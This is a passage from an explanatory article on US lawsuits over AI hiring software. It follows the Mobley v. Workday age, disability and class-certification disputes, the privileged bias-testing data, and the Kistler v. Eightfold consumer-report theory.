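Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, since it didn't find candidates for employers. She let the disparate-impact claims proceed but dismissed the intentional-discrimination claims, because Mobley had alleged no facts showing that Workday intended to discriminate.

In May 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave preliminary approval to a collective action on the age claim. Applicants aged 40 or over could join if, since September 2020, Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened them without recommending them, and either the employer received the result or the software rejected them automatically. The standard at this stage is low, and approval mainly allows the plaintiffs' lawyers to notify people who might join.

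Members don't have to prove they were qualified. Lin explained that qualification is not an element of a disparate-impact claim, though it could affect who receives damages. Either the plaintiffs or Workday could therefore win without anyone measuring how many qualified people the software rejected.

Duane Morris, a law firm, reports that in November 2025 Mobley asked to add three plaintiffs and claims of sex discrimination. Workday challenged parts of the new complaint. Bussing read the ruling of 6 March 2026 and concluded, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, that it changed little, although some commentators treated it as a turning point.

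On 22 June 2026 Lin let the claims under California law proceed, even for applicants and jobs outside the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. A disability claim also survived. HR Dive reports that the plaintiff, who has asthma and survived cancer, links her rejections to screening based on patterns of medical leave and recovery. Lin dismissed a claim made on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure for adding it.

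The age claim has a legal weakness unrelated to the software. Workday argues that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have read the law that way, but Judge Lin has not. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, so a higher court could still reject the claim later.

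### Test results that the plaintiffs can't see

Workday told Reuters that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. The plaintiffs asked for the bias-testing data, and on 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order Workday to hand it over. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she found the data protected by attorney–client privilege because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results.

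A reasonable argument for this protection is that companies may be less willing to look for bias if an opponent can use what they find. But a buyer can't check Workday's public assurance against test results that remain confidential. A company also generally can't use privileged results as evidence in court while withholding them from the other side. An employer that wants to cite a seller's tests in its own defence should find out before signing a contract whether it will be able to produce them.

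### The dispute over class certification

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. BIN 1230, citing Reuters, reports that they allege Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces and so may reproduce past bias. Workday disputes this.

Workday replied on 10 November with two filings. Bot Mutiny reports that one opposes the proposed classes, which Workday says would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years. The other asks Lin to break up the age collective, and the more than 15,000 people who have joined it would then each have to sue separately.

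Workday's main argument is that its customers choose whether to switch the features on and their recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine each job separately. This argument is strongest where recruiters read every application and weaker where they seldom look at people with low scores, which the UK regulator found to be common among the employers it studied.

Workday also argues that "there is no evidence" that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined. Only people whom the AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened belong in the collective. But applicants can't normally see whether an employer switched on an AI feature. In 2025 Workday acknowledged to the court that it can see which customers have enabled AI features and, with a customer's consent, can find the score that Candidate Skills Match gave an applicant. The missing evidence may therefore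 be in records that the applicants don't control.

Workday also argues that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at employers that used the disputed features and at those that didn't. This is weak evidence either way, because few applications lead to an offer and most applicants would report rejection or silence whatever the software did. If a feature cut someone's chance of an offer from 8% to 6%, individual accounts would hardly reveal it. A useful comparison would need the offer rates for similar applicants with the feature on and off.

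The lack of age data is a more serious problem for the plaintiffs. Workday says their expert did not analyse age because the data Workday and its customers produced doesn't include it, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. In 2025, Lin suggested using graduation years instead, but these might not be enough to prove a difference in outcomes.

Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Her decision will determine whether the applicants can continue as a group, which matters because few people could afford to analyse a large company's software over one rejected application.

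### The Eightfold suit over undisclosed scores

In January 2026, two job applicants sued Eightfold, whose software scores job candidates, under consumer law instead of discrimination law. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, they allege that Eightfold's scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the US law on credit reports and background checks, and that the company compiled them without the disclosures the Act requires. At the start of October, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) described that theory as still being tested in the case.

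If the theory succeeds, applicants would gain rights that discrimination law doesn't give them. An employer must give applicants a copy of a consumer report before rejecting them because of it, and applicants can dispute mistakes. The company that prepares the report must follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy" in the information about them.

That standard is easiest to apply to facts. If a parser missed an applicant's nursing licence, she could point to the licence and ask for a correction. It is less clear how she could dispute a score of 2 out of 5 if every fact behind it was right, because the court would first have to decide what a correct score was. Even a successful dispute would correct only her own report, and the seller still wouldn't have to count the other qualified people its software had rejected.
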